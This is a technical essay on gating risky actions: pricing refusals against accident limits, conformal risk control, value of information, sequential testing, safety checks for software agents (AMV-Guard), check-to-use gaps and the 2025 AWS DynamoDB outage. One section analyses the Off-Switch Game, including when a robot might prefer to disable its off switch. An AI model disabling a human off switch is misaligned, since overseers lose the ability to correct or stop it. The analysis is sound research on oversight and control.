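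The ceiling also does less than it seems to for someone who thinks that output never justifies injuries. The gate could have stopped at 600 restarts with 3 expected accidents, but it added 150 restarts and 4.5 expected accidents to maximize coverage under the ceiling. People exposed to those added restarts face an average risk of 3%, three times the ceiling. Someone who wants no restart to carry a risk above 1% wants a limit on each case, which is equivalent to a fixed price.

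The best argument for a limit is that outsiders can check whether it has been met. An inspector can divide accidents by restarts without knowing anything about κ. Coverage is even easier to check, since the gate's log is enough. No count can show that a lost request is worth 5 rather than 3, so two sides can agree that the accident rate was 0.9% and still dispute the price indefinitely. Regulators, insurers and unions can enforce a limit on the accident rate without sharing the factory's values.

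Checking takes a while when accidents are rare, though. The gate needs 299 restarts in a row without an accident before an inspector can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

The calculations so far used the true p for each group of requests. A real factory instead has a score it only half trusts and a record of past cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a method for turning these into a threshold with a guarantee that holds however good or bad the score is.

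Suppose the factory wants accidents in at most 1% of all requests, counting refused requests in the denominator. It proceeds as follows:

1. Collect 999 past requests that played no part in building the score, and find out for each whether somebody was inside. This includes requests that the gate would have refused, so a person has to go and look.
2. Sort them by score, from the safest-looking to the most dangerous-looking.
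3. Go up the list, counting the requests in which somebody was inside.
4. Set the threshold just before the tenth.

The gate would then have caused 9 accidents in the 999 past cases. The method adds one imaginary accident for the new request and checks that (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 1%. For a general loss of at most B in any one case, the factory picks the loosest threshold t for which

[ℓ₁(t) + … + ℓₙ(t) + B] ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

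where ℓᵢ(t) is the loss in past case i at threshold t, n is the number of past cases and α is the limit.

The proof compares the factory with an imaginary assistant who also knows the outcome of the new request. The assistant picks the loosest threshold that keeps the average loss over all 1,000 requests, including the new one, at or below 1%. If the new request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its expected loss at that threshold is at most 1%. The factory doesn't know the new outcome, so it assumes the worst and sets a threshold at least as strict as the assistant's. A stricter threshold never adds an accident, so the factory's expected loss is also at most 1%.

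The guarantee holds however bad the score is. A bad score ranks occupied cages among the safest on the list, so the tenth occupied cage comes early and the gate refuses nearly everything, leaving the factory with little coverage.

The gate also needs at least 99 past cases before it can act. With 98, even if none had an accident, the calculation gives 1 ÷ 99, which is just over 1%, so the gate must refuse every request.

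The guarantee holds on average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the new case and the draw of past cases. A factory with a lucky sample of past cases can therefore end up with too loose a threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of each growth that the program missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

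This proof does not hold for selective risk, because a stricter threshold can raise it. If one of a gate's 100 restarts causes an accident and a stricter threshold removes 50 of the safe ones, selective risk rises from 1% to 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that for losses that can rise in this way, the method can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) fixes this with a correction that depends on how far the threshold moves when one past case is removed. If the score ranks cases well, the threshold hardly moves and the correction is small. One test used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with 1,000 past cases and a target of 90% accuracy on the cases the method answered. The correction was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without it and slightly above 90% with it. An older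 method, which guarantees meeting the limit with high probability instead of on average, answered noticeably fewer cases.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, apply a related method to three small language models that answer multiple-choice questions. For each threshold, they count the errors among the past questions the model answered and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. They then choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. This rule differs from counting to the tenth accident because its guarantee holds with high probability, although they use the same name for it.

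They are concerned that a single threshold for all questions can meet the limit on average while some groups of questions have far more errors than others. So they set separate thresholds for groups, such as hard questions within a subject. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the models then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro test, the same two models either abstained completely or still had some excess errors.

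### When the past cases grow old

All these guarantees assume that the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning every order of the cases is equally likely. Tomorrow's requests must therefore follow the same distribution as last month's. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid method of this kind, but the improvement still requires exchangeability.

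In a factory it fails for ordinary reasons, such as the maintenance crew changing its hours or somebody moving a toolbox inside the fence. Suppose that the accident risk of the requests at 3% rises to 9% after the factory sets its threshold. The gate with the 1% ceiling still acts on 750 requests, but now with 16.5 expected accidents, a selective risk of 2.2%. An inspector would probably notice, but only after the accidents had happened, since a gate that met its limit would have 16 or more accidents in only about one in every 200 batches of 750.

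Salem and colleagues set a single threshold, then changed the mix of question groups without changing the questions themselves. The error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group protects against a change in the mix because each group keeps its own limit. It doesn't help when the questions within a group get harder, or when a new kind of request belongs to no group. When the team changed the wording of the prompts, it had to recalibrate on new data to restore the guarantee.

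Drift can also reduce coverage without changing the error rate, so an inspector who checks only the error rate can miss it. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave a model 6 frames per video instead of 18. At a fixed confidence threshold, the error rate among answered questions stayed at about 9%, but coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

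Researchers have tried to relax the assumption. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the original method to data that are not exchangeable. Angelopoulos expects that weighting past cases would do the same for selective risk, but leaves the details to future work. Ortiz describes a 2025 study by Heng and Soh that made abstention more robust to changes in the inputs by including distance from the training data in the confidence score. Weights help only if somebody knows which old cases still resemble the new ones. A distance score can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same, such as a person moving to where the sensor can't detect them.

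The simplest remedy is to discard old cases and recalibrate on recent ones, but a strict limit needs many cases. At 20 requests a day, the 999 cases took about 50 days to collect. Under a 1% limit, if the factory keeps only the last week, it has 140 cases, and the threshold must be strict enough that none of them would have been an accident. If it keeps only the last four days, it has 80, and the gate has to refuse every restart.

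## The case for holding as time to check

A price and a limit both take p as given. In the restart example, somebody either is inside the guard or isn't, and the 2% reflects only the information available to the gate. An hour's hold can change that information. On this third view, the gate holds in order to get a reading. Holding incurs c, and the reading is worth only as much as it improves the decisions that follow.

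In the earlier example with a perfect check, the gate restarted up to p = 1%, held up to 80% and refused above that. Refusing cost nothing there when somebody was inside. If refusing always costs 5, holding has an expected loss of 1 + 5p, and restarting at once is better only when

100p < 1 + 5p, or p < 1/95, about 1.05%.

The upper threshold stays at 80%, so at p = 75% the gate should still check before refusing, even though somebody is probably in the cage. One time in four the cage is empty, and refusing would then incur a loss of 5 to avoid the loss of 1 from checking.

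### What a reading can change

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave the general method in the 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. Howard's example was a construction company bidding for a contract, and the problem was how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to learn the lowest rival bid. The answer is the expected profit if the company chooses its bid after learning that number, minus the expected profit if it has to choose before. For a gate that counts losses, this becomes

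value of a reading = (lowest expected loss without it) − (average of the lowest expected loss after it).

At p = 2%, restarting has the lowest expected loss without a reading, which is 2. A perfect reading lowers the expected loss to 0.1, because the gate then refuses in 2% of cases, at a loss of 5 each time. The reading is therefore worth 1.9, the most that any sensor can be worth to this gate at this p.

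Real sensors make mistakes. Say the check is right 90% of the time, whether or not somebody is inside, and apply it to 1,000 requests at p = 2%:

| | Sensor reports "clear" | Sensor reports "occupied" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody inside (980) | 882 | 98 |
| Somebody inside (20) | 2 | 18 |

After a "clear" reading, p falls to 2/884, or 0.23%, and the gate restarts. After an "occupied" reading, it rises to 18/116, or 15.5%, and the gate refuses. Over 1,000 requests, the checks add 1,000 to the total loss, the 116 refusals add 580 and the two missed people add 200. The average loss is 1.78 per request, compared with 2 for restarting at once, so checking is slightly better. It would be worse than restarting at once if the loss from the hour's delay were 1.3 instead of 1.

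A less accurate sensor can be worth nothing. With a check that is right 60% of the time, an "occupied" reading raises p from 2% to only 3%. That is still below the 5% at which the gate would refuse, so the gate would restart the press whatever the sensor reported. Although the reading carries some information, the gate shouldn't wait for it, even if it were free.

Wang and colleagues point out an easy mistake, which is to score a check by how far it lowers the risk of the proposed action. In the example, restarting all 1,000 times causes 20 accidents whether or not the sensor is running. With the sensor, two of them follow a "clear" reading and 18 follow an "occupied" one. The average risk of a fixed action can't change, because the readings only divide the same cases into groups. Every check therefore scores zero, minus whatever is deducted for running it, and a gate that uses this score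 never checks. The score can show a gain only if it allows for the gate acting differently after a bad reading.

With the 90% sensor, the gate should restart at once below a p of about 1.7%, check from there up to 25% and refuse above that. On the 1,000 mixed requests from earlier, it restarts 600 at once, checks 350 and refuses the 50 at p = 30%. Its expected loss is about 1,290 including the holds, compared with 1,800 for the priced rule without holds. It ends up with about 903 restarts instead of 850, and 4.6 expected accidents instead of 10.5. The main attraction of checking is that it improves both figures, whereas moving a threshold on a fixed p can only improve one by worsening the other. The drawback is that 350 requests have to wait an hour.

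### When the stakes are too high to check

One might expect a gate to check more as accidents get worse. Keep p at 2%, the sensor at 90% and the price of refusing at 5, and change only L:

| L | Restart now | Refuse now | Check once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 5 | 1.40 | Restart |
| 100 | 2.00 | 5 | 1.78 | Check |
| 1,000 | 20.00 | 5 | 3.58 | Check |
| 3,000 | 60.00 | 5 | 6.00 | Refuse |

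The gate restarts without checking when L, the loss from one accident, is below about 88. It checks when L is between about 88 and 1,710, and refuses without checking when L is higher. The lower threshold is about 88 because checking 1,000 requests prevents 18 accidents but adds 1,580 in losses from delays and refusals, or about 88 per accident prevented.

When an accident is very costly, the two people the sensor misses make checking worse than refusing everything. Checking lets the gate restart the press 884 times, which saves 4,420 compared with refusing everything, but the checks cost 1,000. The remaining 3,420 doesn't cover two accidents if each costs more than 1,710. Above about 2,210, even a "clear" reading leaves too much risk for the gate to restart the press, so the reading can't change the gate's decision.

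Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any p, any price of refusing and any check that is right more than half the time. The probability that the premise is false is p⁺ after a reassuring reading and p⁻ after an alarming one. The gate checks only when L is between κ/p⁻ and κ/p⁺, here 32 and 2,210, and if the check is expensive enough, it never checks. The gate checks however large L gets only if the check is perfect and costs less than (1 − p)κ, or 4.9 in the example, which is what the gate saves by not refusing safe restarts.

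As with the stored shipping address, the reading and its age are the same in every row of the table, but the right decision changes twice.

The proposition allows only one check. At L = 3,000, one "clear" reading isn't enough to justify a restart, so a single reading has no value, but two readings together do. If the gate restarts only after two "clear" readings in a row, and the sensor's errors are independent, it misses somebody once in 5,000 requests. Its expected loss is then about 3.5 per request, against 5 for refusing. A gate that evaluates checks one at a time would never take the first reading.

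### When to stop checking

A gate that can check more than once needs a rule for when to stop. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, traces the classic rule to the Second World War. Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, ran into a testing problem that led the statistician Abraham Wald to sequential analysis. An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance, while Wald's test allows three options after each one: accept the hypothesis, reject it or take another observation.

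For the cage, the test keeps a running ratio:

Λ = (probability of the readings so far if somebody is inside) ÷ (probability of the same readings if nobody is).

The factory chooses two error rates. Let α be the tolerable chance of declaring an empty cage occupied, and β the tolerable chance of declaring an occupied cage empty. Wald's boundaries are approximately

- declare the cage occupied when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α
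- declare it empty when Λ falls to β/(1 − α)
- otherwise take another reading.

With α = 5% and β = 0.2%, the boundaries are about 20 and 1/475. Each "occupied" reading from the 90% sensor multiplies Λ by 9, and each "clear" reading divides it by 9. So the gate classifies the cage as occupied once the "occupied" readings lead by two, and as empty once the "clear" readings lead by three. Restarting takes more evidence than staying stopped because the factory chose a much lower rate for the dangerous error.

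The sequential test takes an average of 3.7 readings when the cage is empty and 2.5 when it is occupied. A test with a fixed number of readings needs six to meet the same two error limits. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with error rates no higher than its own, the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

Wald's boundaries don't depend on p or on the losses assigned to outcomes, so in this form the test suits people who prefer to set limits on error rates. The test also works with assigned losses. The gate multiplies its starting odds by Λ, converts the result to its current p, and compares the loss another reading would add with the loss it would be expected to prevent. This also gives two boundaries, with checking in between. In the example at p = 2%, an "occupied" reading from the first check raises p to 15.5%, which is within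 the range where another check is worthwhile. Checking a second time before refusing lowers the expected loss of the hold from 1.78 to about 1.63.

All of this assumes that each reading adds new evidence. If somebody is standing where the sensor can't see, ten "clear" readings are worth no more than one, but Λ will still fall by a factor of 9 each time. Where possible, a second look should come from a different camera or a person.

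### Waiting before an irreversible step

Economists made a similar argument about when to destroy something that nobody can restore. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued for postponing development when its consequences will become clearer with time. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restated the argument in a two-period model.

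Here is that model with invented numbers. Draining a wetland brings in 10 this year. From next year on, it brings in another 50 in total with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3, the wetland turns out to have been holding back floods, and draining it loses 60. Hydrologists will know which by next year. Draining now is worth 10 + 35 − 18 = 27 on average. Waiting gives up the first 10 but lets the owner drain only if the news is good, which is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 on average, so the owner should wait.

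An owner who forgets that the news is coming will wrongly think draining now is better, because on present knowledge draining next year is worth only 35 − 18 = 17. Fisher and Hanemann's correction for this mistake is 35 − 17 = 18, which they call the quasi-option value. In *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD prefers to use the name for the gain from waiting over the better immediate choice, which here is 35 − 27 = 8. This gain is Howard's value of information. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the two quantities differ, although one bounds the other.

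The rule is the same whichever figure has the name. It is better to wait if the expected loss that waiting avoids (18) is greater than what you would earn in the meantime (10). For the restart with a perfect check, the corresponding numbers are 1.9 and 1.

If the owner could restore the wetland next year at no cost, there would be no reason to wait, because draining now would earn the 10 and keep the choice open. Similarly, a software agent that can move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it has less need to hold, because being able to undo the move lowers L. But an irreversible action can still be right. If the first year brought in 20 instead of 10, the owner should drain now even though draining is permanent. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the 1974 paper never denied this.

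Waiting is also only worthwhile if it can produce useful information. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, and Fisher and Hanemann discuss cases in which only acting resolves it. For example, somebody has to drill a test well to find out whether there is oil in commercial quantities under the California seabed. They call this dependent learning, and it favors taking at least part of the action. The same applies to the gate when a press has just been repaired. Holding the restart for an hour won't show whether the repair worked, but running one slow cycle with everybody outside the fence might. Similarly, when an account is in doubt, a payment agent can send one cent first.

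It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that option value favored more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The chapter found few other estimates. For gates, this is a reason to get L and p roughly right before refining the calculations for holds.

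### Waiting for a person

Checking often means asking someone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this for a robot designed to do what is best for a person but uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Let u be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for switching off. Acting at once is worth E[u] to the robot, and switching itself off is worth 0. A person who always decides correctly lets the action through only when u is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. The gain from waiting is

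E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks u could be good or bad. So even a robot that is fairly confident in its plan has no reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result as exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative value.

For the restart, u is +5 if nobody is inside, because the line runs instead of standing idle, and −95 if somebody is. If the probability p that somebody is inside is 2%, E[max(u, 0)] = 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 and E[u] = 3, so waiting gains 1.9. This equals the value of the perfect check, except that here the operator does the checking.

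Holding helps only if the operator knows something that the gate doesn't. In the game, the person knows what they want, which is hard to write down for a robot. In the factory, the missing fact is whether the cage is empty, and an operator at a panel around the corner may not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person's decision has nothing to do with u, waiting never beats the better of acting and switching off. They compare such a switch-off to a lightning strike. An operator who approves every request out of habit is just as uninformative.

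People also make mistakes. Suppose that the operator wrongly stops a safe restart with probability a and wrongly allows a dangerous one with probability b. The gain from waiting becomes

1.9 − 4.9a − 1.9b.

Wrongly stopping safe restarts reduces the total more, because 98% of requests are safe. If both error rates are 10%, the gain is 1.22. Subtracting 1 for the delay leaves 0.22, the same as for the 90% sensor. If both error rates exceed about 13%, restarting at once is better.

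Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error with a person who slips more often when less is at stake, with

probability of letting the action through = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u/β)),

where β now stands for how erratic the person is. An operator with β = 5 would almost never allow a restart with u = −95, but would stop 27% of the safe ones. The gain from waiting then falls to about 0.58, which doesn't cover the delay. If the robot's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain is

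σ² × E[π′(u)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with u, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions reflect what is good for them. Their counterexample is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

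Making the robot less sure than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that past a certain point it lowers the value the robot produces. The loss is greater when the robot has more options to choose from.

Their analysis assumes a normal distribution and a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

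Two other simplifications matter more for a gate. The game has no penalty for waiting, while a real question at least delays the action, and delays it longer if the person has other questions to answer first. The game also makes the person the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that with another source, the robot might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. A factory with a good sensor may gain little from asking the operator, in which case the argument gives the gate no reason to ask.

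### A gate that buys its checks

Wang and colleagues built these ideas into a gate for software agents called AMV-Guard. It examines only actions that change something outside the agent, and works in steps:

1. A language model and a set of rules list the premises of the action.
2. A statistical model estimates the probability that each stored fact is wrong, from its age, its source, conflicts with other facts and similar features.
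3. The gate calculates the value of each check it can afford and runs the best one, if any is worth its cost.
4. It updates the probabilities and repeats step 3 until no check is worth buying.
5. It then acts or refuses. If a premise has turned out to be almost certainly false, it returns the action to the agent, which can make a new plan.

The gate also includes part of the second view, since it won't act if the probability of serious harm is above 5%, whatever the penalties are.

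When no single check is worthwhile, the gate evaluates pairs of checks. Many actions rest on two doubtful facts, such as a phone number and a working connection, so confirming only one isn't enough. In a development run without pairs, the gate let through only 17% of the safe actions. With pairs, it let through all of them and still no harmful ones.

The main test uses ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with contacts, messages and settings. After the agent has stored its memories, the team changes a fact the action depends on, an irrelevant fact, or nothing. In some cases it also makes the checks noisy, contradictory or unavailable. The agent proposes an action from memory, and every gate evaluates that same action. The team runs the 640 test cases three times, with different random errors in the checks each time.

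The second test uses AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and runs each of 100 tasks twice, once with correct memories and once with stale ones. The team carried over only the part of the gate that assigns a value to checks and decides. Each action has one combined premise and one combined check, so the steps that list premises and choose among checks aren't used.

| Test and gate | Harmful actions | Coverage | Checking cost | Task success |
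|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox: always act | 66.7% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| ToolSandbox: check everything | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| ToolSandbox: checks fixed in advance | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| ToolSandbox: AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 | 73.9% |
| AppWorld: always act | 19.0% | 100% | 0 | 35.5% |
| AppWorld: check everything | 6.3% | 37.4% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| AppWorld: checks fixed in advance | 8.4% | 59.5% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
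| AppWorld: AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 57.4% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

AMV-Guard's 44% coverage in ToolSandbox is better than it sounds, because only a third of the original actions were safe and it let all of them through. The rest of its coverage came from new plans. Checking everything used more resources and was more dangerous, since that gate still acted on noisy readings without assessing the remaining risk. The fairest comparison is with the gate that has the same information but fixes its checks in advance. AMV-Guard matched that gate's safety while using about a third fewer resources on checks.

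The AppWorld result is weaker. AMV-Guard cut harmful actions from 19% to 8%, but task success fell from 35.5% to 28%. AMV-Guard also stopped almost 30% of safe actions. Its rate of harmful actions was only half a percentage point lower than that of the gate with fixed checks, and the 95% interval for its rate runs from about 4% to 12%. It did 21% less checking than the fixed gate but completed fewer tasks.

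The results also depend on the language model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent in ToolSandbox, choosing checks one at a time cut their cost by 59% compared with fixing them in advance, but coverage fell from 45.3% to 39.6% and task success from 74.8% to 70.2%.

Another experiment kept the action and the memory fixed and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones, where it let no harmful action through. A version that ignored the loss let harmful actions through in 64% of the high-loss cases. AMV-Guard also let harmful actions through at the medium level, because it judged most checks not worth making at that loss. A factory that disagrees has to change the loss values, since better sensors alone may not change the decision to skip a check.

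The gate also depends heavily on p. When the team replaced its estimated probabilities with the raw confidence recorded for each memory, the gate ran no checks and let through harmful actions in 66% of cases, about as many as with no gate. This is because the gate calculates little benefit from checking a fact that is rated as almost certainly right.

Wang and colleagues state several other limits. The gate can't check an unlisted premise. The rate of harmful actions rose from 0% to as much as 15% on kinds of apps that were new to the component that lists premises. A bad plan can also pass the gate if all its premises are true. Including harm from mistakes in the agent's plan or its reading of the request, 7% of all ToolSandbox runs ended in harm despite the gate. Someone has to supply the losses by hand where the software gives no signal of them, and the simulators don't count reputational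 damage or delayed harm.

These tests apply a penalty for each check but none for the time a user spends waiting. The gate is also given the reliability of each check, which factory staff would have to find out for themselves. The team changes the simulated world only once, before the agent starts its task, so a fact that the gate has correctly confirmed stays true unless the agent changes it. In the factory, somebody can enter the cage a minute after the sensor has reported it empty.

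## The case for blocking any action that rests on old information

Someone can enter the cage between the scan and the restart, an interval that security engineers call the gap between time of check and time of use. A penalty for refusals, a limit on accidents or a better sensor can't keep people out during that interval, because they all affect a decision that the gate makes before the press moves.

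On the strict view, any change since the check should stop the action until somebody checks again, even if the change looks harmless. Suppose a switch counts how often the door in the fence opens, and the count was 17 during the scan. If the count is 18 when the press is about to restart, the gate blocks the restart and requires a new scan, even though somebody may only have opened the door to look at a gauge. Where nothing counts the changes, an age limit is a cruder substitute. For example, the gate might treat any scan more than ten minutes old as out of date.

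Software agents often have this gap because they read something in one step and act on it in another. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 realistic multi-step tasks, such as banking and travel booking. In 56 of them, a later step relied on information that an earlier step had read and that could have changed since. They labeled the tasks by hand, and the figure doesn't measure how often such changes happen. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the gap as common across ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. The study behind that finding, *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), included runs on real websites, where ordinary refreshes and advertisements can change a page while the agent is deciding what to click.

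### Changes that nobody listed

Those who hold the strict view argue that nobody can write a complete list of the facts an action depends on, so they object to the obvious alternative of checking only those facts. AMV-Guard had trouble making such a list complete for unfamiliar kinds of apps.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of guard on 16 database operations that an agent might carry out, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access. One guard checked a list of conditions at the moment of the write. The other blocked the write if the record's version number had changed for any reason since the agent read it. They also tested five hazards that weren't on the list, including an expired approval and a credential that another process was already replacing. The list guard let all five through in every trial, while the version guard stopped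 three.

The team deliberately chose hazards that the list didn't cover, so the list was bound to fail. The more informative result is that the version guard stopped three hazards without anyone having specified them in advance. It missed a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete, and a quota that had run out, because those changes happened in other tables and didn't change the record's version number.

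The strict remedy is to make the version cover more of what an action depends on. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) applies this remedy to software releases. A system may confirm that an approved file of commands is unchanged even though a script that the file calls has changed. The paper's method therefore calculates a single fingerprint from the contents of every file that the run is configured to read, and a change to any of them voids the approval.

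The main difference between the two approaches is that a list lets through a change nobody thought of, while a strict rule stops the action until somebody looks. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar default for stored information, in which the system denies access unless a rule permits it.

### Version numbers and validation

Databases had this problem long before software agents did. Suppose two clerks both read a stock level of 10, each sells one item, and each writes back 9. The stock is now 8, but the database records 9.

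The simplest remedy is a version number that goes up with every write. A program that read version 17 sends its update on the condition that the version is still 17. The database checks the number and, if it matches, writes the new value, all in one uninterruptible step called compare-and-swap. If two clerks both read version 17, the first update raises the version to 18, so the second update fails and that clerk has to read the stock level again.

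Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, worked out a similar method for transactions, which can read and write many records together:

1. **Read.** The transaction works on private copies and keeps a list of everything it has read.
2. **Validate.** The database compares this list with what other transactions have written since the transaction began. If anything appears on both, validation fails, and the transaction starts again from the beginning.
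3. **Write.** If nothing overlaps, the database publishes the private copies.

In the basic version, the database blocks other transactions from writing from the start of validation until the write is finished. More elaborate versions keep this period short by doing most of the comparing beforehand, but they still end with an indivisible check and write.

A database can't keep its record of past writes forever. In Kung and Robinson's scheme, a transaction fails validation if it has run so long that some of the records it needs are gone, so missing information is treated as a reason to block the action. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, a 2026 design for controlling wireless networks, follows the same rule. It compares versions immediately before sending a command and rejects the command if it can't read the current version.

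### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, an automated system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other companies, acted on an out-of-date check. The disruption that followed lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The account below follows AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. A component called the Planner regularly produced new plans specifying which addresses DNS should list. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, independently applied the plans, so that updates could continue if one failed.

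1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked, once, that it was newer than the plan already in use.
2. This Enactor then ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
4. The faster Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied.
5. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. The check from step 1 was by now stale, so it didn't prevent this.
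6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. That removed every address for the entry and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

From 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs trying to connect to DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region could not find it. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 AM and restored the directory that programs use to find it by 2:25 AM. Launches of new virtual servers kept failing, and AWS didn't fully restore them until 1:50 PM. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call center service heard busy tones or silence. *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and UK taxpayers couldn't get into the tax authority's portal.

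Each write to the directory was a transaction, so two Enactors could never leave an entry half old and half new. But the check that the plan was newer happened outside the transaction. If each write had required the plan in use to be older than the new one, the directory would have rejected the slow Enactor's write in step 5. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and promised to fix the fault before turning it back on. Gergely points out that the summary doesn't explain why one Enactor was so slow.

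This kind of failure was well known. Kleppmann (2016) described a program that pauses while it holds a lease, which is temporary permission to change some data. The lease expires during the pause, and the program resumes and writes anyway, without detecting that time has passed. The documentation of etcd, a store that programs use to coordinate with one another, shows the remedy. Every request carries a number issued with the lease, and the storage checks that number before accepting the write, so the program doesn't have to detect the pause.

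### Deciding and acting in one step

It may seem enough to check again just before acting. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, argues that this moves the gap without closing it, because the new check and the action are still two steps. Write D(s, a) for the gate's decision about action a when the world is in state s. The following can then happen:

1. In state s the action is safe, and the gate decides D(s, a) = allow.
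2. Something outside the gate's control changes the state to s*, in which the action is unsafe.
3. The system carries out the action in state s*, because the recorded decision is still "allow".

A cleverer rule doesn't help, because D already gives the right answer for any state it receives, and here it received s instead of s*. More data doesn't help either, because the gate still has to read the data before it acts. Fernandez concludes that the decision and the action must form one indivisible step, so that no change can come between them. Locks, transactions and compare-and-swap are all ways to do this.

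The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which allow a harmful change to occur at the worst possible moment. Fernandez accepts that there is no gap if nothing else can change the world between the decision and the action, and that a separate check can still make harm less likely. The argument is most useful for showing how many existing systems leave the gap open, including role-based access control, which grants permissions by job, and AWS's permission service. Both decide whether an action is allowed and leave another program to carry it out.

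Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that read and checked a record, then wrote to it as a separate step, leaving a small gap in which the record could change. When they forced a change into that gap, unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of trials, the same as with no guard. When changes arrived at random times, the rate was never above 0.2%, although in one of those settings unguarded writes were unsafe 66% of the time. A last-moment check therefore removes nearly all the risk from chance changes. The case for combining the check and the write into one indivisible step is stronger when somebody might time a change deliberately, or when even one failure in 500 is too many.

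A factory can't run a press inside a database transaction, but it can lock the fence door before the scan and keep it locked until the press stops, so nobody can enter through it after the scan. For a payment, the bank may finish the transfer some time after the gate sends the order, and the gate can't control what changes in between.

### What a hold has to specify

Holding an action for review lengthens the gap between checking it and carrying it out. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits. A request for one more credit goes to a person for approval. While it waits, another request spends the last credit. If the system then carries out the approved request without checking the budget again, spending reaches 11. Fernandez proves that when a reviewer releases a held action, it needs the same indivisible check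 as any other action.

In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) apply the strict rule to approvals like these. Their example is an insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval becomes void and stays void even if the estimate later returns to $4,800. A check that compared only the current amount with the approved amount would miss both changes.

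Other recent designs have similar rules. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), a person's approval of a coding agent's work applies to one exact version and can be used only once, so any new version needs a new approval even if the request looks identical. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) voids an approved invoice payment if the company has since blocked the vendor.

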